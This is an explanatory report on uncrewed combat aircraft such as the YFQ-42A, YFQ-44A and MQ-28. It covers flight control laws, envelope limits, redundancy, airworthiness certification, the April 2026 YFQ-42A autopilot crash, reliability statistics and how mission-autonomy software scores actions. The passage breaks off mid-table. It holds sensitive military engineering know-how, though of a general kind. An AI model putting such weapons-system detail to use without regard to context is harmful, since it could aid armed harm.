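# Flight control, mission autonomy and weapons authority in uncrewed combat aircraft

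## The three layers and the aircraft that have them

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a fighter-like aircraft that has no one aboard, can carry weapons, and carries out orders without anyone steering it by hand. Air forces want them to fly with crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and missiles, and go where a commander would rather not send a pilot. The US Air Force calls its programme Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). It grew out of Skyborg, a set of Air Force Research Laboratory experiments, under way by 2018, that developed software that did not depend on any one airframe.

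Removing the pilot from a combat aircraft leaves three jobs to reassign. Something has to keep the aircraft flying safely, something has to decide what it does next, and someone has to decide whether it may fire. Separate software, equipment and people increasingly do these jobs, which raises the question of how well they work together.

### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury make up Increment 1, the first batch of the CCA programme. F stands for fighter, Q for uncrewed and Y for prototype; the production aircraft drop the Y. General David Allvin, then Air Force Chief of Staff, designated them the service's first uncrewed fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

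By 30 November 2026 the Air Force had ordered both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A into production, and each had fired its first air-to-air missile, as Rogoway reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). General Atomics is already building production aircraft with its own money while government funding plans advance, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. In October, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A in flight. Two aircraft of each type then flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*, relaying The War Zone. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, so it placed its first production orders before it had tested the aircraft in a large force.

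Boeing builds the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia. Arthur reported in February 2026 that the Royal Australian Air Force was on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028 (*Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*). The MQ-28 has since dropped its first bomb (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike*, 2026).

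Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet made by the drone maker Baykar, entered the Turkish inventory on 19 November with the delivery of three aircraft. Baykar calls this a world first, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Turquie : Erdogan salue « un jour historique »* (2026) reports that no independent source had confirmed the claim. Entry into the inventory also does not establish that the jets are operational, since Baykar has not said which branch received them or given a date for operational use.

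Similar software has flown in crewed jets too, with a pilot aboard to take over. The two best-known cases are the X-62A, a modified American F-16, and Sweden's Gripen E.

### Three questions, two kinds of software and a permission

The flight control layer flies the aircraft safely, keeping it stable, within its limits, and able to take off, navigate and land.

Mission autonomy is the software that turns an order into tactics by choosing the aircraft's next action from those available.

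Weapons authority is the right to permit an aircraft to use a weapon against a target. People hold this right under orders and law, and equipment enforces it. An authorisation is a particular permission to fire, with its own target, limits and duration.

The US programme formally divides its software into two parts, which correspond to the first two questions. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, explained the division at a February 2026 panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Flight autonomy, the programme's name for its flight control software, covers the parts "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software". These parts make the aircraft fly, keep it safe and let it perform basic functions. Mission autonomy holds the tactics, techniques and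 procedures, which Helfrich likened to what a pilot brings to the fight.

His reason for the split was speed. The Air Force can revise the mission software often, or replace it with another company's, without changing the safety-critical part. RTX Collins and Shield AI supply mission autonomy for aircraft that General Atomics and Anduril build, and a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines how the two parts connect.

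In practice the line is less clear than the definition suggests. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the new aircraft. He told the same panel that his unit treats mission autonomy much like a student pilot, who starts with the basics of staying in the assigned airspace and avoiding other aircraft. These are safety matters, but the unit uses them to test the mission software. Jensen gave the example of a strike package of 150 aircraft, in which every crew has to rely on the autonomous ones to keep to their own block of airspace. An aircraft can stray into another's block even when it is stable and within its structural limits.

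Jensen also called mission autonomy "the pilot in the seat", and the comparison remains common in press reports about "AI pilots". It overstates how much mission autonomy controls. A pilot in the seat operates the stick and the trigger, whereas mission autonomy has to go through flight control to move the aircraft and needs a person's permission to fire.

That permission comes from a human operator rather than a third program. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that a human operator will decide whether to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the service's most critical acquisition programmes, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot has defined. The two claims are compatible only if permitting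 a shot and executing it are different acts. The threefold division used here is therefore analytical. It separates three questions and does not reproduce the architecture of the US programme or any other.

The division into three layers does fit what happens in flight. In its bombing test the MQ-28 took off and flew without anyone steering it, and manoeuvred to a release point that reduced its exposure to simulated threats. According to Australian Defence Magazine, it released the bomb only after an operator at the ground control station authorised the attack. That operator worked for Boeing, which is acceptable on a test range but would be much harder to accept in a war.

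The table sets the layers side by side. Its time scales are rough orders of magnitude and not the specification of any one aircraft.

| | Flight control | Mission autonomy | Weapons authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Airspeed, attitude, position; the heading, speed and altitude that mission autonomy requests | The operator's order; tracks of other aircraft; boundaries, fuel and weapons left | Orders and rules of engagement; identification of the target; the request to fire |
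| Outputs | Movements of control surfaces; engine thrust | Route, manoeuvres, use of sensors, requests to fire | An authorisation or a refusal, and the state of the equipment that enforces it |
| Time scale | Hundredths of a second for stability; minutes for navigation | Seconds to minutes | Hours or days for the rules; seconds to minutes for one decision |
| Typical failure | A bad sensor reading leads to loss of control | A manoeuvre that is safe to fly but wrong for the order | Permission for the wrong target, or a shot without permission |
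| Kind of evidence | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Many simulated missions, then flights to compare with them | Legal review, training and decision records; hazard analysis and tests of the equipment |

### What changes when the pilot leaves

In a single-seat fighter, one pilot does all three jobs, though in modern fighters computers help with the first by adjusting the control surfaces many times a second. The pilot who feels the aircraft shudder at the edge of a stall is also lining up the shot, and has read the day's rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when crews may use force. No messages have to pass between the jobs. When the jobs are split into separate layers, any information one layer needs from another has to cross an interface, and someone has to have anticipated that need.

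People on the ground handle all three layers for the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a control station, usually linked to the aircraft by satellite. The pilot flies it by hand or through an autopilot. The crew decides where to go and what to look at, and fires when the chain of command permits it. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a route that the crew loaded in advance. It does not plan attacks on its own.

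So a CCA differs from an MQ-9 mainly in the second job. In the October demonstration, the F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to a YFQ-44A, and the software aboard worked out the manoeuvres, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. The demonstration involved one pilot and one uncrewed aircraft, and the combat tasks were simulated. It showed that the method works in flight, but not how well it would work with several aircraft, a jammed radio and an opponent who shoots back.

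The pilot in that test was the operator, the person on the ground or in another aircraft who commands the uncrewed aircraft at a given moment. Commands travel over a data link, a radio connection for digital messages. Jensen said at the February panel that the operator enters a command on a tablet, the link carries it to the mission autonomy, and return messages let the operator check whether the aircraft is doing what they intended.

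The words "at a given moment" matter because Jensen expects no CCA to have a single operator. Dozens of people may deal with one aircraft in a day, and command may pass from one crewed fighter to another during a mission. At each handover, both people and the aircraft need the same information about who is in charge.

Operators also change with practice. Helfrich said the first pilots to try the tablet wanted all the information and control over every detail. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it short orders, like plays in a football game. Their change in preference is little evidence of how often the software is wrong, and pilots who see less information will also notice fewer of its errors.

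### Airworthiness, hazards and safety evidence

Airworthiness is an official finding that an aircraft can fly safely in a stated configuration and within stated limits. It applies to a particular build of the aircraft with particular software, not to the design in general. If the configuration changes, someone has to establish that the finding still holds. ExecutiveGov reports that separating mission software from safety-critical flight systems lets the Air Force update the mission software without affecting airworthiness. This can be true only if nothing the new mission software requests can take the aircraft outside the limits that the finding assumed.

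Airworthiness has a narrow scope. An airworthy aircraft can still attack the wrong target.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or serious damage. Engineers rate it by how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. They can trace a specific hazard, such as "the missile leaves the aircraft without an authorisation", through wiring and software, but "the autonomy is unreliable" is too vague to trace. A missile that stays on the aircraft after a valid authorisation is usually a failed mission rather than a hazard, so the two errors need different treatment.

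Safety evidence is the analyses, tests and records offered to show that a stated hazard is acceptably unlikely. Much of what the programmes have made public is less specific. Helfrich reported in February that both mission autonomy products had performed in flight as they had in simulation, while the teams were still learning how to account for wind and shear. This suggests that the simulator is realistic, but it becomes safety evidence only once someone states which hazard it bears on and how rare that hazard must be.

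Flight hours alone will not show that a rare, catastrophic failure is rare enough. Baykar's three Kızılelmas entered service after 600 test and training sorties, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory*. If the sorties were independent and alike, and the chance of a particular dangerous failure was p per sortie, the chance of completing all 600 without it was (1 − p)^600. That falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.005, so a record free of that failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in 200 sorties. Treating the sorties as alike is also generous, because prototypes and their software change during testing, and early sorties are weaker evidence about the final version. The rest of the safety case has to come from analysis, ground tests and a design that keeps one fault from becoming an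 accident.

### An invented intercept

One invented example, with invented figures, will illustrate all the layers. It follows the pattern of a real test that General Atomics announced in February 2026. An F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger to fly a combat air patrol, change its waypoints and carry out simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

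An uncrewed aircraft with two air-to-air missiles begins on patrol, flying an oval at 30,000 feet, 50 kilometres east of a crewed fighter whose pilot is its operator. It may move between 25,000 and 35,000 feet, but it may not cross a boundary line further east and does not have permission to fire.

Then a radar picks up an unknown aircraft approaching from beyond the line, and the displays label it Track 7. The operator selects it on the tablet and orders an intercept that gets close enough to identify it but stays west of the line.

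During the approach, mission autonomy compares several routes and picks one that curves in from the north. It sends flight control a stream of headings, speeds and altitudes. One of the turns would overstress the wings at the current speed, so flight control flies a wider one, and mission autonomy has to recalculate the route from the aircraft's actual position.

Track 7 is now west of the line and 40 kilometres away, and the sensor data match a hostile type. Mission autonomy sends a request to fire that gives the track, the grounds for the identification, the range and how long a shot will remain possible (90 seconds).

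The operator has the right to decide under the day's rules of engagement. If satisfied, the operator authorises one missile, at Track 7 only, within the next 60 seconds, and only while Track 7 is west of the line. The equipment on the aircraft then enables one missile, and the aircraft launches it. If a controller on the ground instead reports an overdue friendly aircraft in the same area without a working radio, the operator refuses, and the uncrewed aircraft follows Track 7 at a distance with both missiles still aboard. If the data link fails after the request has gone out but before an answer arrives, the aircraft may not fire, even though it has a hostile identification, a good position and 90 seconds to act.

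## Flight control and the evidence that it is safe

When the data link in the intercept fails, the uncrewed aircraft receives no new orders, but it stays in level flight because the control loop that keeps it stable runs on computers aboard. Sensors measure the aircraft's motion, and software estimates its state from those measurements. A control law then calculates how far each control surface should move, and actuators (motors or hydraulic jacks) move the surfaces. The sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the cycle repeats, typically 50 or more times a second.

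### From sensors to control surfaces

Gyroscopes measure how fast the aircraft is rotating, and accelerometers measure the forces on it. An inertial unit can calculate position and attitude from these measurements without external signals, but its small errors add up, and even a good unit drifts by about a nautical mile an hour. Satellite navigation does not drift, though an enemy can jam it. Pressure probes measure airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, but ice or water can block them.

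Software combines the measurements, usually with some form of Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state from the last one, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of its difference from the new measurement. If it predicts an altitude of 9,000 metres, the sensor reads 9,010 and the fraction is 0.2, the new estimate is 9,002. The more reliable the sensor is relative to the prediction, the larger the fraction. Every later step relies on this estimate, so a bad one can cause the aircraft to fly into the ground even if the flight controls are working correctly.

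A simple control law for holding the nose at a chosen angle is

δ = K_θ(θ_c − θ) − K_q q

Here θ is the pitch angle, or how far the nose points above the horizon, and θ_c is its target. The pitch rate q is how fast the nose is rising. The result δ is the deflection of the elevator, a surface at the tail, and is positive when it raises the nose. The gains K_θ and K_q are numbers that the designers choose.

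Suppose the nose is at 2 degrees, the target is 5 degrees and the aircraft is not rotating. With K_θ = 1.5 and K_q = 0.5, the elevator moves 4.5 degrees. A moment later the nose is at 4 degrees and rising at 4 degrees a second, so the formula gives 1.5 − 2, or half a degree the other way. This slows the nose before it reaches the target. Without the q term, the nose would tend to swing past the target and come back.

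This law leaves an error when the aircraft's balance changes. If the aircraft has just released a weapon and now needs a constant 3 degrees of elevator to fly level, the law supplies those 3 degrees only while the nose is 2 degrees off target. Designers therefore add a term that accumulates the error over time and grows until the error is gone. They also have to stop the term accumulating when the elevator reaches its mechanical stop, or the aircraft will overshoot badly afterwards.

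Aerodynamic force grows with the square of airspeed, so the same control-surface deflection has four times as much effect at 400 knots as at 200. The software therefore has to reduce the gains as the aircraft accelerates.

### Envelope limits

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which the aircraft may fly. In a fight, the limits that matter most are angle of attack and load factor. The wing stalls and loses lift if the angle of attack is too high, and the structure breaks if the load factor is too high. The load factor, n, is lift divided by weight, and pilots express it in g.

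The greatest load factor a wing can produce at a given speed is about (V/V_s)², where V is the airspeed and V_s is the stalling speed in level flight. A hypothetical aircraft with a stalling speed of 130 knots and a structural limit of 7 g can pull only 4 g at 260 knots, and pulling harder stalls it. At 390 knots its wing could produce 9 g and be damaged. The two limits meet at about 344 knots, so the software has to guard against stalling below that speed and overload above it. V_s also rises with weight, so the software needs the aircraft's current weight.

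In the intercept, flight control widened a turn that would have overstressed the wings. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g√(n² − 1)), where V is the speed, n is the load factor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres a second, a turn of 900 metres radius takes a little over 7 g. If the limit with missiles aboard is 5 g, the tightest turn at that speed has a radius of 1,300 metres, and mission autonomy has to plan turns at least that wide.

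### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics reported no injuries and paused flight testing that day (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). The aircraft was a total loss. After a joint review with the Air Force, the company attributed the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026).

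So the fault was in flight control, which press reports about "AI pilots" tend to ignore. David Alexander, who heads General Atomics' aircraft business, told Aviation Week in June that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The CCA needed what he called a fighter autopilot, which had flown "like 43 flights" (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Designers apply the envelope limits to the commands entering this autopilot and scale those commands with speed, which Alexander described as the complicated part.

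Trimble identifies the new design as a non-linear inversion autopilot. The simple law above reacts to errors. An inversion law contains a mathematical model of the aircraft, and it calculates backwards from the motion it has to produce to the surface deflection that should produce it. A much simplified model of pitch is

q̇ = −aα + bδ

where q̇ is the pitch acceleration, α is the change in angle of attack from level flight, a is the strength of the aircraft's natural tendency to return to level, and b is the power of the elevator. To get a desired acceleration q̇_d, the software solves for δ, using its own stored value of a, written â. If b is right but â is wrong, the aircraft's actual acceleration is

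q̇ = q̇_d + (â − a)α

The extra term is dangerous if the software places the centre of gravity too far forward. Because a is larger the further forward the centre of gravity is, â then exceeds a, and the extra term pushes the nose up harder the higher it already is. Ordinary feedback can correct a small error of this kind but not a large one, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover. General Atomics' account gives neither the size nor the direction of the error, so the algebra shows how such a fault could cause a crash but does not reconstruct the accident.

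### Redundant computers and voting

Fighters normally carry several flight control computers that run the same calculation in parallel. With two computers, a difference between their outputs reveals a fault but not which computer has it. With three, the system can take the middle value of each output and exclude a computer whose outputs keep differing from the others. A fourth lets the system tolerate another failure. Designers duplicate sensors, power supplies and actuators for the same reason.

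The gain from redundancy is large if failures are independent. If each of three computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three computers at once, such as a power surge or a flaw in the code. The chance of such a shared failure is 1 in a million per hour, more than thirty times the chance of independent failures, so adding a fourth computer would hardly change the total.

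Voting can protect against a broken computer, but not against an error that all the computers share. If they all run the same software with the same wrong centre of gravity, their outputs will match and the vote won't detect the error. The US Air Force lost a crewed B-2 bomber in a similar way at Guam in 2008. Moisture in the bomber's air pressure sensors upset their calibration on the ground, so its computers calculated a false airspeed and angle of attack at take-off and pitched the nose up steeply. The bomber stalled, and both pilots ejected.

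### Taking off, landing and losing the link

Automatic take-off software uses the aircraft's weight, the weather and the length of the runway to calculate when to raise the nose and the last point at which the aircraft can still brake to a stop. During the run, it compares the actual acceleration with the prediction and either continues or stops. A pilot who feels that the aircraft is heavier than expected can hold it on the runway a few seconds longer, but software will do so only if a designer has written that check.

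An aircraft needs an accurate height estimate to land. Descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots, it sinks at nearly 4 metres a second, which is too fast to touch down. In the last moments, a simple landing law reduces the sink rate as the aircraft gets lower, for example by setting it to (h + 2.5)/5 metres a second, where h is the height in metres. The aircraft then touches down at 0.5 metres a second, when h is zero. If the height estimate is 10 metres too high, it hits the runway at 2.5 metres a second. The same error would be trivial at 30,000 feet, but it matters at landing, so aircraft often use a radar altimeter or precise satellite corrections to land.

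Anduril emphasised from the start that nobody flew its aircraft by hand. *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that the company described the piloting of the YFQ-44A's first test flight as semi-autonomous. Here the term means that software carries out the flight under human orders.

Engineers have good reason to keep the stability loop off the data link, because delay makes corrections arrive late, and a correction that is late enough pushes in the wrong direction. For a loop that responds at 2 radians a second, a quarter-second delay adds about 29 degrees of phase lag, the usual measure of delay within a cycle. Designers commonly allow a margin of about 45 degrees. A one-second delay adds 115 degrees and makes the loop unstable. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025) reports that the flight performance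 of remotely piloted aircraft deteriorated drastically as delays and interruptions used up the stability margin.

A CCA that loses its link therefore remains controllable, but its software must choose a flight path without an operator. Usually the aircraft waits a set time in case the link returns, then follows a preloaded route to a holding point, as an MQ-9 does, and lands by itself. Procedures differed between manufacturers, which made the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*. In a strike package, the crews in neighbouring blocks of airspace need to predict the aircraft's flight path.

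Jamming makes a lost control link more dangerous because it can cut off every aircraft in a formation at once. If they all fly to the same holding point at the same altitude, they could collide, even though the procedure is safe for a single aircraft. The jammer may also block satellite navigation, so each aircraft would have to find a runway using an inertial unit whose position error grows over time. Planners can assign each aircraft its own altitude and add other ways of fixing position, but they have to test losing the link and satellite navigation together as well as separately.

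### What an airworthiness finding rests on

The US military's main list of airworthiness criteria is a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. Its 2014 edition, 516C, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), has chapters on structures, flight technology, propulsion, system safety, computer systems and software, and the carriage of weapons, among other subjects. A fault like the YFQ-42A's involves several of these chapters, because weight and balance belong with structures, the control law with flight technology and the code with software. Three teams can therefore each finish their own work and still miss an error in the information they pass to one another.

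The current edition, 516D, came out on 29 May 2026. According to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), each criterion now consists of a standard and a method for showing compliance, and the handbook separates the checks engineers must complete before flight testing from those that can wait until operations or operational testing. The methods are examination, analysis, demonstration and test.

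In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), Dayton Aerospace, a consultancy that advises on certification, expected each standard in 516D to include a specific, measurable quantity. That would be a change from the Department of Defense's 2008 edition, which contained only qualitative criteria. The firm also expected existing contracts to stay with 516C and new ones to adopt 516D, without mixing the two. The Air Force awarded the CCA production contracts in June 2026, within weeks of the changeover, after the prototypes had flown under older contracts.

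The handbook gives guidance, and each programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft. Failing a criterion does not automatically ground the aircraft. Under U.S. Air Force bulletin AWB-013A, engineers link each unmet criterion to a specific safety hazard and include it in the risk assessment. According to bulletin AWB-160, a programme should obtain a type certificate before dedicated operational testing. To receive one, the design must substantially meet its criteria. Prototypes can fly earlier under a more limited flight release.

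The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) puts the two heaviest groups of uncrewed aircraft through the same standard airworthiness process as crewed aircraft. They can go through a less demanding process only if the aircraft costs less than $1 million to replace and the approval covers only flight testing. The assessment includes the control station, which may be in another aircraft. It excludes the communication network's equipment but must account for the network's delays, errors and interruptions. NATO's airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft, *STANAG 4671*, also covers the ground segment, with separate parts on the data link and the control station.

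### Software assurance and hazard analysis

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, sets out how developers of civil aircraft software should show that the software meets its requirements. Developers must produce more evidence when a software failure could do more harm. Military programmes often adopt DO-178C or an equivalent.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Coverage that tests must reach |
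|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every decision, and each condition's separate effect on it |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No set coverage |

One line of code can illustrate the difference between levels A and B. Suppose the software applies full braking if the wheels are on the ground and either a landing or an aborted take-off is under way. At level B, two tests can be enough, one in which the brakes come on and one in which they do not. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough if they are chosen well.

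Meeting all 71 objectives of DO-178C does not establish a failure rate. The standard requires developers to trace code to requirements and tests to both, and it is much better at catching code that departs from its requirements than at catching a bad requirement. If a specification gives a formula for the centre of gravity that ignores a half-empty fuel tank, code that implements the formula correctly will still produce the wrong answer when the tank is half-empty. Reviewers may notice the error in the specification, but it will not show up in the coverage figures.

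Software that has learned its behaviour from data fits this scheme poorly, because nobody can trace a single number inside a neural network to a particular requirement. In 2022 the Air Force issued an advisory on using AI functions to support safety-critical ones (Dayton Aerospace, *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*). Engineers can place a run-time monitor, a simple trusted function that can override a complex one, between learned software and the controls.

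Hazard analysis starts with the accident and works back to its causes. One hazard is that the aircraft takes off with the wrong centre of gravity in its control law. Someone could enter the wrong load, a fuel gauge could fail, or the software could mishandle correct figures. An analyst assigns each cause a probability and looks for a barrier against it. If people enter the wrong load once in 1,000 flights, and a check against the weight measured by landing-gear sensors misses one such error in 100, the chance of an undetected loading error is 1 in 100,000 per flight.

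A software mistake causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, unlike a fuel gauge, which fails at random. The probability of failure is the chance of meeting those conditions, which may be zero for months and then 100 per cent on the first flight with a new weapon. The landing-gear check still helps if it does not use the same faulty calculation.

### Widening the envelope in stages

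Engineers use flight tests to check their model of the aircraft. They begin with slow taxi runs, then make short flights at moderate speed, and then extend the range of speed, altitude and load in small steps. Before each step they predict how the aircraft will respond, and if the measurements do not match, they stop and correct the model before continuing. This method depends on problems growing gradually enough to show up before they become dangerous. If a calculation is right for one loading and badly wrong for another, tests at the first loading give no such warning.

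Weapons need their own sequence of tests because they change the aircraft's weight, balance and airflow. The YFQ-44A began flight testing in October 2025 and carried inert missiles early in 2026 while engineers collected handling data. Engineers then checked the data connection between aircraft and weapon before the YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 missile at a simulated target in July (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). The YFQ-42A went through similar steps before its November launch. Engineers used inert weapons to assess its handling and its response to operator commands (Indian Defense News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*, 2026). It carries its missiles in an internal bay, so every launch also exposes a large cavity to the airflow.

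The last steps involve flying close to other aircraft, so a flight control fault could destroy those aircraft too. By September the YFQ-44A had flown alongside crewed F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In November several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised air combat tactics under Shield AI's mission software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

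### Why flight hours cannot carry the case

The calculation for the Kızılelma's 600 sorties is simpler in flight hours. If a particular failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying n hours without one is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so after n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour.

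Showing a loss rate no worse than one per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a loss. Ten test aircraft each flying 20 hours a week would need nearly 29 years. If one aircraft is lost along the way, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the required flying time rises to about 470,000 hours.

An aircraft that meets the standard can also easily fail the test. One whose true loss rate is exactly one per 100,000 hours has only a 5 per cent chance of flying 300,000 hours without a loss. To have about a three in four chance of passing, an aircraft would need a loss rate one-tenth of the standard.

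General Atomics' fighter autopilot was much further from this kind of proof. Even 43 flights without a failure would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 7 per cent per flight. Counting the crash as one failure in those 43 raises the upper bound to about 11 per cent. The repaired software is a new version, and the old record applies to it only to the extent that engineers have good reason to think the repair affected nothing else. The standard autopilot's 9.3 million hours are useful experience with the company's methods, but they provide very little evidence about how an inversion law behaves in a snap turn.

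Flight hours are a poor measure of testing for some hazards. The YFQ-42A crashed just after take-off, and a ten-hour flight with one take-off tests the take-off software only once. Programmes can get more from each flight by concentrating on the dangerous phases, and they can simulate thousands of take-offs overnight. But if the simulator uses the same wrong centre of gravity as the autopilot, every simulated take-off will appear to succeed.

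Design evidence can establish failure rates too low to demonstrate by flying, because it breaks the problem into parts. A laboratory can show that one computer fails less than once in 10,000 hours by running ten of them for 3,000 hours each. If the computers fail independently, engineers can then calculate the much lower failure rate of three computers with voting. The result depends mostly on that independence, which engineers have to establish by examining the design's power supplies, wiring, shared code and shared assumptions.

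### How reliable does an aircraft without a crew need to be?

No one aboard dies when a CCA crashes, so the required reliability depends on who is underneath it and who is flying nearby. A rough formula for the danger on the ground is

deaths per flight hour = λ × A × D

where λ is the crash rate per hour, A is the area in which the crash would kill people, and D is the number of people per square kilometre. Suppose A is 0.002 square kilometres and the limit is one expected death per million flight hours (both figures are invented). Over desert with one person per square kilometre, the aircraft could crash once every 2,000 hours and stay within the limit. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, it could crash only once every 2 million hours.

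The same aircraft can therefore be safe enough for a desert range but far from safe enough to fly over a city. For comparison, American fighter types have typically lost about one to three aircraft per 100,000 flight hours over their service lives. SAE's *ARP94910* (2012), a guide to flight control for military uncrewed aircraft, covers aircraft that mainly use military operating areas. The US civil regulator, by contrast, wrote special airworthiness criteria for Wing's Hummingbird, a delivery drone less than five feet long that was to fly over people, with one pilot in charge of up to 20 (Federal Register, 2024). Restricting where an aircraft flies can make up for weak reliability, but an air force that wants to move its CCAs between ordinary bases gives up some of that protection.

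The risk to nearby aircraft sets a stricter safety limit than the risk to people on the ground. Even over an empty desert, a CCA that turns the wrong way can kill the crew of the fighter beside it. Engineers therefore have to treat a crash involving only the CCA and a collision with another aircraft as separate hazards with different acceptable rates. A design can reduce the risk of one by accepting more risk of the other. For example, a CCA with a doubtful position estimate can be made to leave the formation, even if it might then run out of fuel.

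Air forces often call aircraft of this class attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some of them, though still built to return and fly again. Redundant equipment is therefore worth buying only if it prevents enough losses to cover its price. For example, an extra set of flight control equipment might cost $1 million and cut the crash rate of a $25 million aircraft from one in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000. If the aircraft flies 2,000 hours in its life, the equipment saves about $4 million in expected losses. If it sits in storage and flies only 200 hours, the saving is less than half a million, and the simpler aircraft is the better purchase. Designers can also save weight by accepting a smaller margin of structural strength. Crewed aircraft normally have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest expected load, while some uncrewed ones have used a factor of 1.25.

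The argument has limits. The Air Force plans an overall fleet of 1,000 CCAs, according to ExecutiveGov. If each flew 200 hours a year, a crash rate of one in 10,000 hours would destroy 20 aircraft a year in peacetime. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also classes any loss of $10 million or more as "catastrophic", the same category as a death and the most severe one. Air Force leaders have spoken of a CCA costing a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. That price would be well above the threshold, so the loss of an "attritable" CCA would count as catastrophic even if it crashed on empty land.

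The willingness to lose aircraft makes most sense in testing. Colonel Helfrich said the response to the April crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. He has a point, since the crash exposed a serious fault over a desert with no one aboard, and the programme was flying again in just over six weeks. But finding one fault early does not show how many remain, and the two risks are separate only while test aircraft and operational aircraft are separate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that General Atomics had already built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production when flights resumed. The production contract followed within weeks.

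## How mission autonomy chooses among permitted actions, and how it is tested

Flight control can fly a dozen routes safely, but only a few of them carry out the operator's order. In the hypothetical intercept, the operator told the aircraft to get close enough to Track 7 to identify it and to stay west of the boundary line. The order didn't specify a heading, speed or altitude, so mission autonomy has to choose them and revise them whenever Track 7 turns.

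### From an order to a request

The companies that write mission autonomy software publish little about how it chooses among permitted actions. The choice involves six steps, although one piece of code may do several at once.

The software first turns the order into a goal (a sensor view good enough to tell what type of aircraft Track 7 is) and a set of limits (the line, the altitude band, no permission to fire). Then it reads the tactical picture, an estimate of which aircraft are nearby, where they are going and whose they are. The estimate combines the aircraft's own sensor data with data from other aircraft. Next the software lists candidate actions, removes those that the order or the limits forbid, scores the rest, and sends the highest-scoring one to flight control as a request. Flight control may not be able to fly the requested action exactly, as when it widened the turn, so the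 software keeps repeating these steps from the aircraft's actual position.

In symbols, the choice is

a* = arg max V(a, ŝ), over all a in P(ŝ)

Here ŝ is the tactical picture, P(ŝ) is the set of candidate actions permitted if the picture is right, and V is the value the software gives to an action. The software chooses a*, the action in P(ŝ) with the highest value.

Suppose the software has three options for the intercept. It scores each from 0 to 1 on three criteria: identification (how soon and how well the aircraft would see Track 7), position (how well placed the aircraft would be if Track 7 proved hostile) and fuel (how much fuel the option would save). The designers have weighted these criteria 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

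| Candidate | Identification | Position | Fuel | Weighted total | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
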